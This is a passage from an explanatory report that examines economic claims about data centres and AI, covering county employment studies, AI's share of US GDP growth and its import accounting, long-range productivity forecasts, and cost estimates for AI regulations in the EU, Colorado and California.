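Alvarez and colleagues used a shift-share design. A county near a major fibre-optic junction is more likely to attract data centres when the industry expands worldwide. Growth in Chinese data-centre revenue reflects that expansion, but conditions in an Ohio county can't have caused it. The researchers therefore predicted each county's data-centre growth by multiplying its closeness to fibre by Chinese growth. They made a second prediction from the county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980 and growth in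 the rest of the world. They then tested whether employment rose more where predicted growth was larger.

The first version of the study covers about 3,130 counties from 1995 to 2020. A roughly 2.7-fold rise in a county's data-centre revenue was associated with 3.9% more total employment. In comparisons between counties in the same state, the estimate fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

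The college measure may also reflect other advantages that places with many college graduates in 1980 had over the next 40 years, including software companies and universities. Employment in those places might have grown quickly without any data centres. One of the study's additional checks implies that a county with a data centre gained about 19% more employment over 25 years, compared with 15% in Bahar and Wright's uncorrected regression. Data centres alone probably did not cause such a large gain.

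Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced these measures with terrain that made long fibre routes cheap to build, and with points where a data centre can connect to the network. The new predictions don't systematically match how counties grew before the modern expansion of data centres, which answers part of the objection. The researchers still find positive effects on total employment, construction and wages, along with upward pressure on house prices and, later, electricity prices.

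### Why the estimates differ

The studies measure different things, and this accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Study | Comparison | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, working paper | A weighted mix of counties without a large data centre | 4–5% more private jobs after six years |
| Brookings, updated summary | Places where companies cancelled a data centre | Roughly 100–200 jobs in a typical county |
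| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without a data centre | 3.5% more jobs in the longer term, negligible outside cities |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Counties where worldwide growth predicted less expansion | 3.9% more jobs for a 2.7-fold rise in data-centre revenue |
| Hicks | Texas counties without a data centre | No significant net effect |

About half of the counties in Bahar and Wright's working paper eventually had more than one data centre, so the paper's estimate covers everything that followed the first opening. Hicks estimated the effect of each additional data centre, which should be smaller. Studies of total employment can also include growth that had other causes, while studies of data-processing employment leave out the restaurants and builders that may benefit.

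Bahar and Wright's working paper seems to contradict Yue and Zeng on rural areas. Bahar and Wright found a larger percentage gain in rural counties (5.6%) than in urban ones (3.3%), but they called a county rural if its employment was below the median for counties that got a data centre. Judging from their main result, that median was roughly 100,000 private jobs, so many of these "rural" counties may have been fairly large. Yue and Zeng separated metropolitan counties from the rest, which is closer to what most people mean by rural, so their result is probably more relevant to a small farming county.

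The working paper also allows a rough check on PwC's multiplier. Bahar and Wright estimated that the median county with only hyperscale data centres had four facilities and about 1,640 new jobs. The number of staff at each facility is uncertain. If each employed 75 people, there would be 5.5 total jobs for every direct job, the same as PwC's multiplier. The ratio would be 3.3 with 125 people each, and 2 with 200. PwC's multipliers are therefore not absurd for such a county, although this calculation depends on an estimate of total employment that the updated summary no longer reports.

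### Local gains and national gains

These county estimates cannot simply be added up to give a national total, because some of the workers would have had jobs elsewhere. Suppose a data centre raises employment in one county by 400, but 200 of those workers left jobs in a second county and their old employers do not replace them. The country gains only 200 jobs. If a researcher uses the second county as the comparison, the measured effect is 600, because the second county's loss of 200 is added to the first county's gain of 400.

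Bahar and Wright's working paper tested whether data centres mainly take jobs from neighbouring counties. Employment in counties next to those that host hyperscale data centres rose by a little over 1% in the first few years, then returned to about where it would have been otherwise. Across commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people live and work, employment rose by 1.7%. Both results count against the idea that the jobs come mainly from neighbouring counties.

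The commuting-zone result, a 1.7% gain in jobs, would be more than 13,000 jobs in a zone of average size in the sample, which had about 780,000. Data centres with a few hundred staff could hardly cause a gain that large, and some of it probably reflects growth that would have happened anyway. The tests also can't detect workers who came from farther away, as specialised construction crews often do.

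Jobs can move between industries as well as places. Hicks notes that since 2010 data processing and hosting has gained 256,000 jobs nationally, while wired telecommunications has lost 294,000. He suspects that many of the same people, sometimes at the same companies, now do work classified under a different industry. A study of data processing alone would count their jobs as new.

County studies can also miss job gains elsewhere in the country. If a data centre in Texas buys cooling equipment from a factory in Wisconsin, the factory's new workers aren't counted in the Texas county's employment. PwC's national model includes these jobs, though it assumes nobody had to leave other work to fill them.

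### What the industry gets right

Most of the studies found that data centres increase local employment, at least in some industries or places. The jobs pay well. PwC's figures imply average labour income of about $164,000 per direct job in 2024, including benefits. NetChoice puts average pay for entry-level technicians above $100,000, while CBS News cites a median of $88,000 for technicians in general. Data centres can also pay a lot of local tax, so a county that collects it might reasonably welcome a project that brings few permanent jobs.

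The construction boom is also real. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that Goldman Sachs estimates construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. This is far below the 4.7 million temporary jobs in the American Edge forecast, but that forecast adds up jobs over many projects, while Goldman estimates how many extra jobs exist at one time. PwC's figures imply only about 166,000 construction jobs among the industry's suppliers and in the wider economy in 2024, so its construction estimate seems modest.

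Goldman's figure is closer to a net effect than PwC's total because it subtracts the earlier trend, but it doesn't show how many of the builders would otherwise have worked on something else. Baker observes that other construction has been falling, which suggests that some of them would have.

These differences matter when someone cites 5.5 million jobs against a regulation. A rule that discouraged new data centres would mainly threaten the jobs that depend on capital spending. By PwC's figures, a 10% fall in that spending would affect about 171,000 jobs, and the net loss would be smaller if some of those workers found other projects. Most of the remaining jobs depend on data centres already running, and a rise in the cost of building new ones would give companies little reason to close them.

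## AI's share of economic growth

Claims about AI's share of economic growth start from official statistics, so they don't require a commissioned study or a multiplier. But those statistics have no separate category for AI, so estimates of its share vary widely. For the first quarter of 2026, they range from about a third to more than three quarters of US growth.

Politicians have used such estimates against regulation. In November 2025 President Trump wrote that AI investment was helping to make the US economy the "hottest" in the world, but that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine", according to Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year*.

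### How an imported server enters GDP

The usual formula for GDP adds up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is consumer spending, I is investment (including new houses and changes in inventories), G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. GDP measures only what a country produces, but C, I and G include spending on foreign goods. Subtracting M removes that spending.

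Suppose a company in Virginia buys a $3 million rack of servers from abroad. Investment and imports each rise by $3 million. GDP stays the same because the formula subtracts imports, which only cancels the $3 million already counted under investment.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, estimates that a modern rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building, power supply and cooling. The servers make up roughly two thirds of that. If the servers are imported and everything else is American, the project adds $4.5 million to investment and $3 million to imports, so GDP rises by about $1.5 million.

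American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of them, and firms in other countries often assemble the AI servers. US imports of servers nearly doubled in value in the first nine months of 2025, and most came from Mexico and Vietnam. Subtracting imports from AI's contribution to US growth may remove too much, because part of a server's price covers American chip design, and Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may not fully record that income as an export.

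Once the servers are running, they can add much more to GDP. Cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent out a rack of them, and running it costs about $0.2 million, so even at the lowest price a rack produces roughly $6.4 million of value added a year. On this basis, Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment has.

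That forecast depends on companies keeping the racks fully rented at current prices, which could fall as more data centres open. It also depends on who the customers are. A household's subscription counts directly as consumer spending, but when a carmaker rents the servers, GDP rises only if the carmaker's output becomes more valuable. GDP also doesn't subtract the cost of replacing servers, which quickly wear out or become obsolete.

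### Where the 75% comes from

A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. If software were 2.5% of GDP and grew by 20%, it would contribute 0.5 percentage points. Dividing that by total GDP growth gives software's share of growth.

Sacks's claim that AI supplied 75% of growth in the first quarter of 2026 is easy to reproduce. Bove added up the contributions of information processing equipment, software, and research and development, and got 1.52 percentage points, which is 76% of the 2.0% annual rate at which GDP grew.

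The division is correct, but the 1.52 points are a gross contribution, before subtracting imports. They also cover much more than AI, since research and development includes drug companies' work, and information processing equipment includes photocopiers.

Consumer spending contributed 1.08 points in the same quarter, or 54% of growth by the same method. The two shares add up to 130%. Gross shares can total more than 100% because other items, mainly imports, subtract from growth.

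The third quarter provides a more extreme example. According to JEC Republicans' *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), from members of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, the first official estimate of growth was made up as follows:

| Component | Contribution (points) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.5 | 74% |
| Business investment | 1.8 | 53% |
| Inventories | 1.6 | 47% |
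| Government spending | 0.9 | 26% |
| Housing | −0.1 | −3% |
| Net exports | −3.3 | −97% |
| Total | 3.4 | 100% |

The four positive components add up to 200% of growth. An advocate for any of them could cite its large share without mentioning imports.

The figures behind the 75% were also provisional. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) explains that the agency estimated computer investment from import data and software investment from a "judgmental trend". The same shipments of computers therefore entered the calculation once as investment and once as imports, which are subtracted from GDP. Quoting only the investment leaves out that subtraction.

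### The Federal Reserve economists' estimate

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, estimates AI's contribution to GDP growth. It adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracts net imports of computers and their parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports the result for the first quarter of 2026 as 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth, or about 35%.

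The gross contribution was about 1.18 points, before subtracting 0.45 points for net imports. That subtraction accounts for a little over half of the gap between the net estimate and Bove's 1.52. The rest comes from newer data and a narrower set of categories that excludes research and development.

Some imported computers go to households, and subtracting those from business investment would be a mistake. Soto and colleagues therefore count only a fraction of computer imports:

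w = CG / (CG + CS)

where CG is imports of capital goods, such as machinery, and CS is imports of consumer goods. If the country imports $75 billion of capital goods and $25 billion of consumer goods, w is 0.75, and they subtract three quarters of computer imports. If businesses actually buy nine tenths of the imported computers, they have subtracted too little and AI's contribution will look too large.

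They also don't subtract imported cooling systems and electrical equipment. Computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed cited by Axios. Soto and colleagues also leave out investment in communications equipment, some of which goes into data centres, which lowers their estimate. They describe their method as imperfect, and "about a third" is probably as precise as the data allow.

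### How revisions change the share

BEA revises its growth figures as better data arrive. It first put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0%. By June it had cut that to 1.6% and then raised it to 2.1%, according to Haver Analytics, a data company. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised it again in September, to 2.5%. Each revision changes AI's share of growth even if AI's contribution stays the same:

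| Date of estimate | GDP growth | Share if AI contributed 1.52 points (gross) | Share if AI contributed 0.73 points (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 2.0% | 76% | 37% |
| May | 1.6% | 95% | 46% |
| June | 2.1% | 72% | 35% |
| September | 2.5% | 61% | 29% |

In practice, AI's contribution changes too. When growth stood at 1.6%, the same Federal Reserve economists estimated AI's net contribution at 0.63 percentage points, or 39% of growth, according to Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*. The June revision raised measured growth mainly because BEA cut its estimate of import growth from 21.1% to 11.8%.

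Shares become meaningless when growth is close to zero. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed almost 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, after subtracting imports. At the time, GDP appeared to have shrunk by 0.6%, so technology's "share of growth" was about −50%. BEA now estimates that GDP grew by 0.1% that quarter, according to a chart published by Brown, so the same 0.3 points would be a 300% share. Percentage points are much less misleading than shares, though they sound less impressive.

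### Estimates for 2025

The Harvard economist Jason Furman made the best-known estimate for 2025. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his calculation that information processing equipment and software made up only 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of the year.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published a lower gross figure. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) compares investment in AI-related categories with investment during the dot-com boom. According to Signal Briefing (2026), it found that these categories contributed 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 points for similar categories in 2000. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, gave the lowest estimate, saying that AI investment had contributed "basically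 zero" to growth in 2025.

| Estimate | Period in 2025 | Gross or net of imports | Contribution | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | January–June | Gross | About 1.5 points | 92% |
| Rubinton and Patro | January–September | Gross | 0.97 points | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by spending | January–September | Net | 0.2–0.6 points, depending on the quarter | About 20% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by value added | January–June | Net (domestic production only) | 0.5–0.7 points, depending on the quarter | About 40% |
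| Hatzius | Whole year | Net | "Basically zero" | About 0% |

People often misquote Furman's figure. The trade association CCIA attributes the 92% to data-centre construction, and Lichtenberg's headline also refers to data centres. But Furman's calculation left out buildings, which are a separate category, and the categories he used include a lot of equipment and software used outside data centres.

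Much of the gap between 92% and 39% comes from the third quarter, when GDP grew quickly and technology investment slowed. Imports explain little of it, because neither figure subtracts them. Gizmodo assigns the 39% to the third quarter alone, but 0.97 percentage points is 39% of 2.5%, the average growth rate over all nine months.

The two net estimates based on spending differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, although they look further apart as shares of growth. Carpinelli and colleagues put technology's share at about 20%, but their rounded quarterly contributions average less than 0.4 points, which would make the share nearer 15%. Hatzius put the contribution at "basically zero" and gave imports as a major reason, saying that much of the investment adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea.

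The value-added method measures what American technology industries produce, including the services they sell from existing data centres, so it captures income that a count of new equipment misses. However, the 40% figure reflects the technology sector more than AI, because roughly half of the contribution came from computer systems design, an industry with many IT consultants whose work may have little to do with AI.

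### The second and third quarters of 2026

Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, shows how much the choice of categories matters when the period stays the same. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, compared the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, which smooths out some of the swings between quarters:

| What counts as AI investment | Gross or net | Share of growth |
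|---|---|---|
| All information processing equipment, software and data centres | Gross | 50.2% |
| Computers and software | Gross | 44% |
| Computers, software and data centres | Net | 36% |

He considers the last measure the fairest, but lowers it to about a third because some of the spending is unrelated to AI. He wrote before BEA's September revisions, which raised the estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. Higher growth alone would reduce AI's share, but BEA also revised investment upwards.

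AI investment grew very fast in the third quarter. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reported annual growth rates of 37.4% for information processing equipment and 9.6% for software. BEA later raised its estimate of GDP growth to 4.3%, partly because of stronger investment in AI and software.

Imports also grew very fast. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn used the revised data to compare investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. He found that the investment added about as much to growth as the imports subtracted, so the net contribution of these categories to the fastest growth in three years was close to zero.

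That result probably understates AI's contribution, because Chinn's calculation doesn't separate out data-centre and power-station construction, much of which is domestic. Inventories may matter as well. If a company imports chips and keeps them in a warehouse, they count as both imports and inventories, and the two cancel out. A calculation that includes the imports but leaves out the inventories makes AI appear to reduce growth.

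Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, links the surge in imports to US tariffs on polysilicon products due to start on 4 December, which gave companies a reason to stock up. It cites analysts who calculated that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off growth, and concludes that AI investment is holding the American economy back. This is the opposite of Sacks's mistake, because the article counts the imports and leaves out the investment.

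### What would have happened without the boom

The Platypus Economics newsletter article *the economy grew mostly ai did it* attributes more than three fifths of economic growth over five quarters to AI-related spending, but cautions that this figure does not estimate what growth would have been without that spending.

Furman reasoned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown faster. He guessed that this extra growth might have made up for about half of what the boom contributed. If so, growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 46% lower without AI, rather than his original figure of 92%.

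Some evidence suggests that AI has displaced other investment. Knightley found that business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from late 2024 to early 2026. Baker notes that prices for computers and related equipment, which had been falling for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, raising costs for any business that needs a computer. He also reports a common view that AI spending caused most of the past year's rise in long-term interest rates, which was about one percentage point, though he isn't sure he agrees.

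However, other investment faced problems unrelated to AI. Factory construction fell after a government programme for semiconductor plants ended, and high mortgage rates discouraged house building. Some of the workers and money now in AI might otherwise have gone unused.

The end of the boom could still cause harm even if its net contribution to growth were near zero. If companies stopped buying imported servers, investment and imports would fall together, and GDP would hardly change. But the companies would also stop hiring builders and electricians.

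### Spending driven by share prices

AI can also raise growth by making shareholders richer, because people tend to spend more when their shares rise. This spending appears in GDP as purchases such as restaurant meals and holidays, so estimates based on technology investment miss it. *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, by Josh Bivens of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, treats this effect as even more important than how much equipment is imported. Bivens estimates that AI investment and the extra consumer spending together add more than a percentage point to growth.

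Knightley estimated the consumer spending separately. Household financial assets had risen by $33 trillion since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He assumed that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which gives about $500 billion over three and a half years, or $144 billion a year, about 0.44% of GDP.

The result depends heavily on the 1.5-cent figure. Knightley cites a Federal Reserve paper that estimated 0.8 cents for the richest fifth of households, who own most of the assets, and an average of 2.6 cents for all households before 2020. Using those estimates instead would give totals of about $260 billion and $860 billion. He also attributes the whole rise in household financial assets to AI, although some of it would surely have happened anyway.

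If Bivens and Knightley are right, the economy depends on AI more than the net investment figures indicate. But it depends partly on AI share prices, which can fall without new regulation. Bivens thinks AI shares are in a bubble whose collapse would end much of the investment.

### Gains that GDP records late or misses

Investment figures also leave out what AI does for the people who use it. Soto and colleagues note that in experiments, AI tools consistently make people more productive at particular tasks, but that there is no clear effect yet in the national data. Productivity has grown faster in industries where AI can do more of the work, such as information and finance, but the gap between those industries and the rest has been fairly steady.

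Several factors may explain why AI has not raised productivity more. Writing code faster doesn't help a company much if the delay is in testing it. Many firms that have adopted AI still use it lightly, and with earlier technologies the gains often came years after the investment. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives that Gizmodo describes, about 70% of firms used AI, but about 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity.

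Some gains from AI may already exist without showing up in GDP. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month this year and next, but next year's version can do ten times as much. Unless statisticians adjust for the improvement, they will record no growth. McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimates that American AI production was worth about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of GDP. Adjusted for quality, this production was growing by about 2,600% a year, and official statistics missed most of that growth.

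A 2,600% rise means 27 times as much AI output, the result of more data centres, faster chips and more efficient algorithms. Users aren't necessarily 27 times better off, because they may use much of the extra output for things they value only slightly. The rise is still evidence that net investment figures could greatly understate AI's value, especially to people who pay little or nothing for it.

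### Forecasts for the next decade

Long-range forecasts try to predict these productivity gains, so they differ greatly from estimates of AI's current share of growth. In 2023 Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani forecast that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. That doesn't contradict the "basically zero" for 2025 from Hatzius, also of Goldman Sachs, because buying servers can add little to an economy even if using them later adds a lot.

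The 7% is the total gain over the decade, which comes to about 0.7% a year. Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI could eventually do about a quarter of the work in the United States, that businesses would adopt it widely, and that most displaced workers would find other jobs. If adoption took 20 years instead of ten, the same gain would come to about 0.3% a year.

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of each by about 14.4%. Multiplying the three gives the gain in productivity:

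0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That is about 0.7% over the decade, or roughly a tenth of Goldman's figure. The two forecasts measure slightly different things, but most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will do. Acemoglu's result is very sensitive to its three inputs. Doubling all of them would multiply it by eight, to about 5%.

Acemoglu chose his inputs when AI could do much less than it can now. Soto and colleagues cite measurements by the research group METR showing that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. That is a good reason to raise his first input, the share of tasks that AI can affect. His second input depends on how quickly businesses reorganise their work around AI, which has happened much more slowly than AI has improved.

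## Predictions of what regulation will cost

Even a perfect forecast of what AI will add to the economy would not show how much a particular rule would reduce that gain. Anyone who cites 5.5 million data-centre jobs as an argument against a disclosure law would still have to estimate how many fewer jobs there would be under the law.

A prediction of what a rule will cost needs three other numbers: the compliance cost per firm (c), the number of firms the rule covers (N), and the investment lost for each dollar of compliance cost (r). Then

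direct cost = c × N

lost investment = c × N × r

Suppose a testing requirement costs each of 50 AI developers $4 million a year, for a total direct cost of $200 million. If firms cut investment by a dollar for every dollar they spend on compliance, investment falls by $200 million, which is 0.05% of the total in an industry that invests $400 billion a year. If the industry doubled in size but the same 50 developers did the same tests, the drop in investment would still be $200 million.

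The effect on investment is the hardest of the three to estimate. It may be close to zero if firms pay for compliance out of profits that would otherwise have gone to shareholders. It could be very large if a rule delays an important product by a year or persuades a company to leave the market, in which case the compliance bill would greatly understate the harm. An opponent of a rule can reasonably argue that this will happen, but needs evidence about the rule, not about the industry's size.

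### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared cost forecasts with later measurements for 28 rules, many of them American environmental and workplace-safety regulations. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

Forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost per factory, were more accurate than forecasts of total costs. The federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies forecast unit costs too low about as often as too high. Forecasts of total costs tended to be too high because the rules changed what companies did less than regulators had expected. Suppose a regulator predicts that 1,000 factories will each spend $1 million on filters, but 400 of them ignore the rule or already have filters. The total cost is $600 million instead of $1 billion, even though the regulator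 was right about the price of a filter. The rule also removes less pollution than predicted, so its benefits are smaller too.

By contrast, rules that gave firms an economic incentive, for example by letting them trade pollution permits, consistently had lower unit costs than forecast, partly because firms found cheaper ways to comply.

Most of the forecasts came from government agencies, so the study provides little evidence about how well industries predict their own costs. In a notorious forecast from 1974, American plastics manufacturers warned that a strict workplace limit on vinyl chloride, a gas that causes cancer, could cost at least $65 billion and eliminate around two million jobs. Losses that large were plausible only if much of the industry and many of its customers shut down. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later put the actual cost at less than $300 million.

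Regulators have also badly underestimated costs. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American public companies assess their internal financial controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission expected this to cost an average of $91,000 a year per company, not counting outside auditors' fees. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, 217 companies reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. That figure included auditors' fees and the companies were mostly large, but these differences explain only part of the gap. Many AI safety requirements also consist of assessments, records and audits, so Sarbanes-Oxley may be a better precedent for them than a rule about factory filters.

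Estimates of compliance costs can also omit the products lost to regulation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, caused about a third of them to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left may have had few users, but no estimate of paperwork costs would have included the useful apps that developers never created.

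### Regulation and jobs

Regulation that raises costs can either reduce or increase employment. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih separated three effects in *Jobs versus the Environment* (2002). Higher costs raise prices, so customers buy less and firms need fewer workers. But firms also need extra workers to produce the same amount while complying with the rule. The new way of working may also use more or less labour for each dollar spent.

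In four heavily polluting American industries (paper, plastics, oil refining and steel), an extra $1 million of environmental spending was associated with an average net gain of 1.5 jobs, with a standard error of 2.2. The true effect could therefore be a small loss or a small gain, but a large loss in those industries is unlikely.

*Does Regulation Kill Jobs?* (2013), a book of research edited by Coglianese, Finkel and Carrigan, similarly suggests that regulation has had little effect on the total number of American jobs, though it can move jobs between places and industries.

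Those moves can be very costly for the people involved. The economist Michael Greenstone found in 2002 that counties under stricter air-pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, so the comparison would count them twice, as in the comparison of neighbouring counties with data centres. Reed Walker, also an economist, later estimated that the average worker in a newly regulated industry lost the equivalent of about 20% of a year's earnings, mostly because some workers lost their jobs and earned less afterwards. A governor has good reason to worry about such losses even if the total number of jobs nationally barely changes.

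This research is mainly about factories. An AI developer might be able to move more easily than a steel mill, or might spend less on compliance because it can automate some of the paperwork. The findings are a reason to distrust very large forecasts of job losses, but they can't be used to estimate the losses from regulating AI.

### The European Union's AI Act

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*. It predicted that the proposed law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The report's cost data came from a study that researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, helped write for the European Commission.

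Three of the CEPS researchers, Laurer, Renda and Yeung, objected in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Their study had estimated that compliance would add about €29,000, or 17%, to the cost of a €170,000 AI system. That figure applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, which the Commission expected to make up 5–15% of AI applications. It also assumed that a company was not already doing any of the required work. If that were true of every company and a tenth of AI spending went on high-risk systems, the extra cost would be 1.7% of all AI spending.

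A 17% rise in cost also need not cause a 17% fall in investment. A hospital that badly wants a diagnostic system may pay the extra and so spend more on AI, while a firm with a marginal project may cancel it.

The Center for Data Innovation also warned that a small firm could face costs of up to €400,000, or 40% of the profit of a business with €10 million in sales and a 10% profit margin. Most of that sum was for setting up a quality-management system. A firm that already had one wouldn't have to pay for it, and a firm with several AI products could spread the cost across them. The warning was therefore misleading as a description of the average firm, but it was reasonable for a start-up with one high-risk product, which might well have to pay most of the €400,000.

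Laurer and colleagues were defending their own work, and their total depends heavily on how many systems count as high-risk. The German initiative appliedAI later examined 106 business AI systems and classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but couldn't classify the other 40%. If all the unclear cases were high-risk and accounted for a similar share of spending, the average extra cost would be almost 10%. The number of systems a law covers can matter more than the cost of each one, as it did in Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's research.

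### Colorado's 1%

The Common Sense Institute based its estimate of 40,000 jobs lost to Colorado's AI law on an assumed 1% rise in production costs, not on costs per firm. The estimate depends on that assumption being accurate. If the model responds roughly in proportion, a 0.1% rise would mean a loss of about 4,000 jobs, and a 2% rise would mean about 80,000.

For a company with annual costs of $500 million, 1% is $5 million a year, enough to employ more than 30 compliance staff at $150,000 each. A few companies with many AI systems might need that many. But the assumption applies the same percentage to whole industries, including firms that would have little to do under the law because they don't use AI to make important decisions about people.

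The institute could have built its estimate by asking companies how many systems the law covered and how many hours an assessment would take. Those answers would also have been uncertain, and companies that opposed the law might have exaggerated. But readers could have checked them against similar laws elsewhere, which is difficult to do with a percentage alone.

### California's first estimate

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020 through Proposition 24, built a cost estimate from the bottom up. The agency drafted rules that would require businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess risks to people's privacy. Businesses would also have to tell people about their use of automated decisionmaking technology, such as software that screens job applicants, and often let them opt out.

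In August 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* put the number of businesses covered at 52,326 and the first-year cost at $3.5 billion:

| Part of the rules | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion |
| Automated decisions | $835 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million |

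The automated-decision rules made up less than a quarter of the $3.5 billion total, so calling that total the cost of regulating AI is misleading.

*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of the California economy to estimate the effects of these costs. It predicts that in the first year, $3.5 billion of compliance costs would reduce investment by $31 billion (almost nine dollars for each dollar of compliance costs), the state's GDP by $27 billion and employment by 98,000 jobs.

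Behnke and colleagues explain that investment reacts to profit, which falls by a larger percentage than revenue. If a firm has $100 of sales and $10 of profit, a $1 cost equals 1% of its sales but 10% of its profit. This is a sensible reason to expect some response, but a ratio of nine to one is very large for a cost that falls mostly in the first year. The job losses also look large, at about 28 for every $1 million of cost. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih found no significant job losses per $1 million in the four industries they studied, although they did not examine the rest of the economy.

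Savings affect the model's predictions just as strongly. The agency expected audits and risk assessments to prevent cybercrime, and by the tenth year the expected savings were so large that the model predicted 233,000 extra jobs. The predicted losses and gains both depend on how strongly investment responds to profit.

### The Chamber of Commerce's reply

The California Chamber of Commerce asked the consultancy Capitol Matrix Consulting to review the estimate. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, argued that the agency had understated the costs and overstated the benefits.

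Several of their objections about costs were good. The agency had counted wages but not health insurance, pensions and other benefits, which add 30% or more to the cost of an employee. It had left out companies based in other states that sell to Californians, and these might raise prices or leave the market. It had also counted the cost of adding an opt-out to a website, but not the continuing cost of having a person make the decision for everyone who opts out.

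Genest and Williams also estimated the cost of lost innovation. They cited Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI could raise world GDP by 7%, and calculated that a 7% gain would be worth $400 billion a year to California by 2036. They concluded that policies that stifled "even a small fraction" of automated decisionmaking would cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

This argument uses the total gain when it needs the part that the rules would prevent. The rules would have to prevent 2.5% of the gain to cost $10 billion a year, and 10% to cost $40 billion. Genest and Williams didn't estimate what fraction the rules would prevent. Goldman's forecast also covered generative AI in every kind of work, but the most costly of the rules on automated decisions concerned particular uses of personal data. The draft did require risk assessments for training some AI models, but requiring an assessment is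 much less restrictive than banning the training.

Losses of tens of billions would have been consistent with the agency's own model, which predicted that the state's GDP would fall by $27 billion in the first year. But the agency had at least derived that figure from an estimate of what businesses would have to do.

*Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers*, an article from the Chamber's news service, CalChamber Alert, repeated the reasoning from 7% to tens of billions. A later Chamber campaign page, *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, called the consultants' review "independent", although the Chamber had requested it. The page also quoted the agency's prediction of 126,000 lost jobs by 2030 but left out the larger gains that the same model predicted for later years.

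The Chamber's page put the cost to business at $14 billion over ten years "by CPPA's own estimates", but the agency's total was $9.7 billion. The Chamber may have added the first-year cost of $3.5 billion to ten years at the annual average of $1.08 billion. That would count the first year twice, because the average already included it.

### From $834 million to $143 million

In May 2025 the agency's board voted unanimously to narrow the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on significant matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. The board dropped behavioural advertising, which targets people according to their online activity, and removed the phrase "artificial intelligence". LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, a republished CalMatters article, reported that the first-year cost to businesses would fall from $834 million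 to $143 million.

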